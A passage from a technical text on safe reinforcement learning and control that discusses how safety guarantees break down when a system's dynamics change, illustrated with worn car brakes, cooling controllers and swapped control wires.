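The guarantees from Prajapat and colleagues and from Wendl and colleagues assume that the dynamics stay the same. Both methods keep only models that fit the data from every stage of learning. If the system changes, the agent may already have ruled out the model that is now correct, and new data cannot bring it back. In Prajapat and colleagues' theorem, the safe set also never shrinks.

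Suppose the car that learned to drive at 10.5 m/s towards a wall 10 metres away has worn brakes a year later and can slow down at only 4 m/s². It now needs nearly 14 metres to stop. A designer can allow for gradual wear by widening the range of plausible models over time. If braking can weaken by at most 0.1 m/s² per day, the car should assume 5 m/s² instead of 5.5 after five days without a test, and drive no faster than 10 m/s. A gentle braking test would restore the higher limit. The daily bound does not cover sudden changes in braking, such as those caused by a shower of rain.

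The cooling controllers handle change more informally. Luo and colleagues retrain their networks every day on all the data collected to date, so recent changes affect the networks but old data still influence them. Lazic and colleagues' controller updates its model when a prediction is off by more than two standard deviations. They note that drift and rare conditions may require new exploration during long operation, but they did not test this.

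Ray and colleagues' method handles a changing drift better because it uses only the most recent moment of data. It still depends on knowing which way the controls push. If the electrician swaps the wires overnight, the agent can't detect the swap from the previous day's data, and its first command in the morning is as risky as if it had learned nothing. The vehicle should therefore park far enough from the pit to test both commands safely before it sets off.
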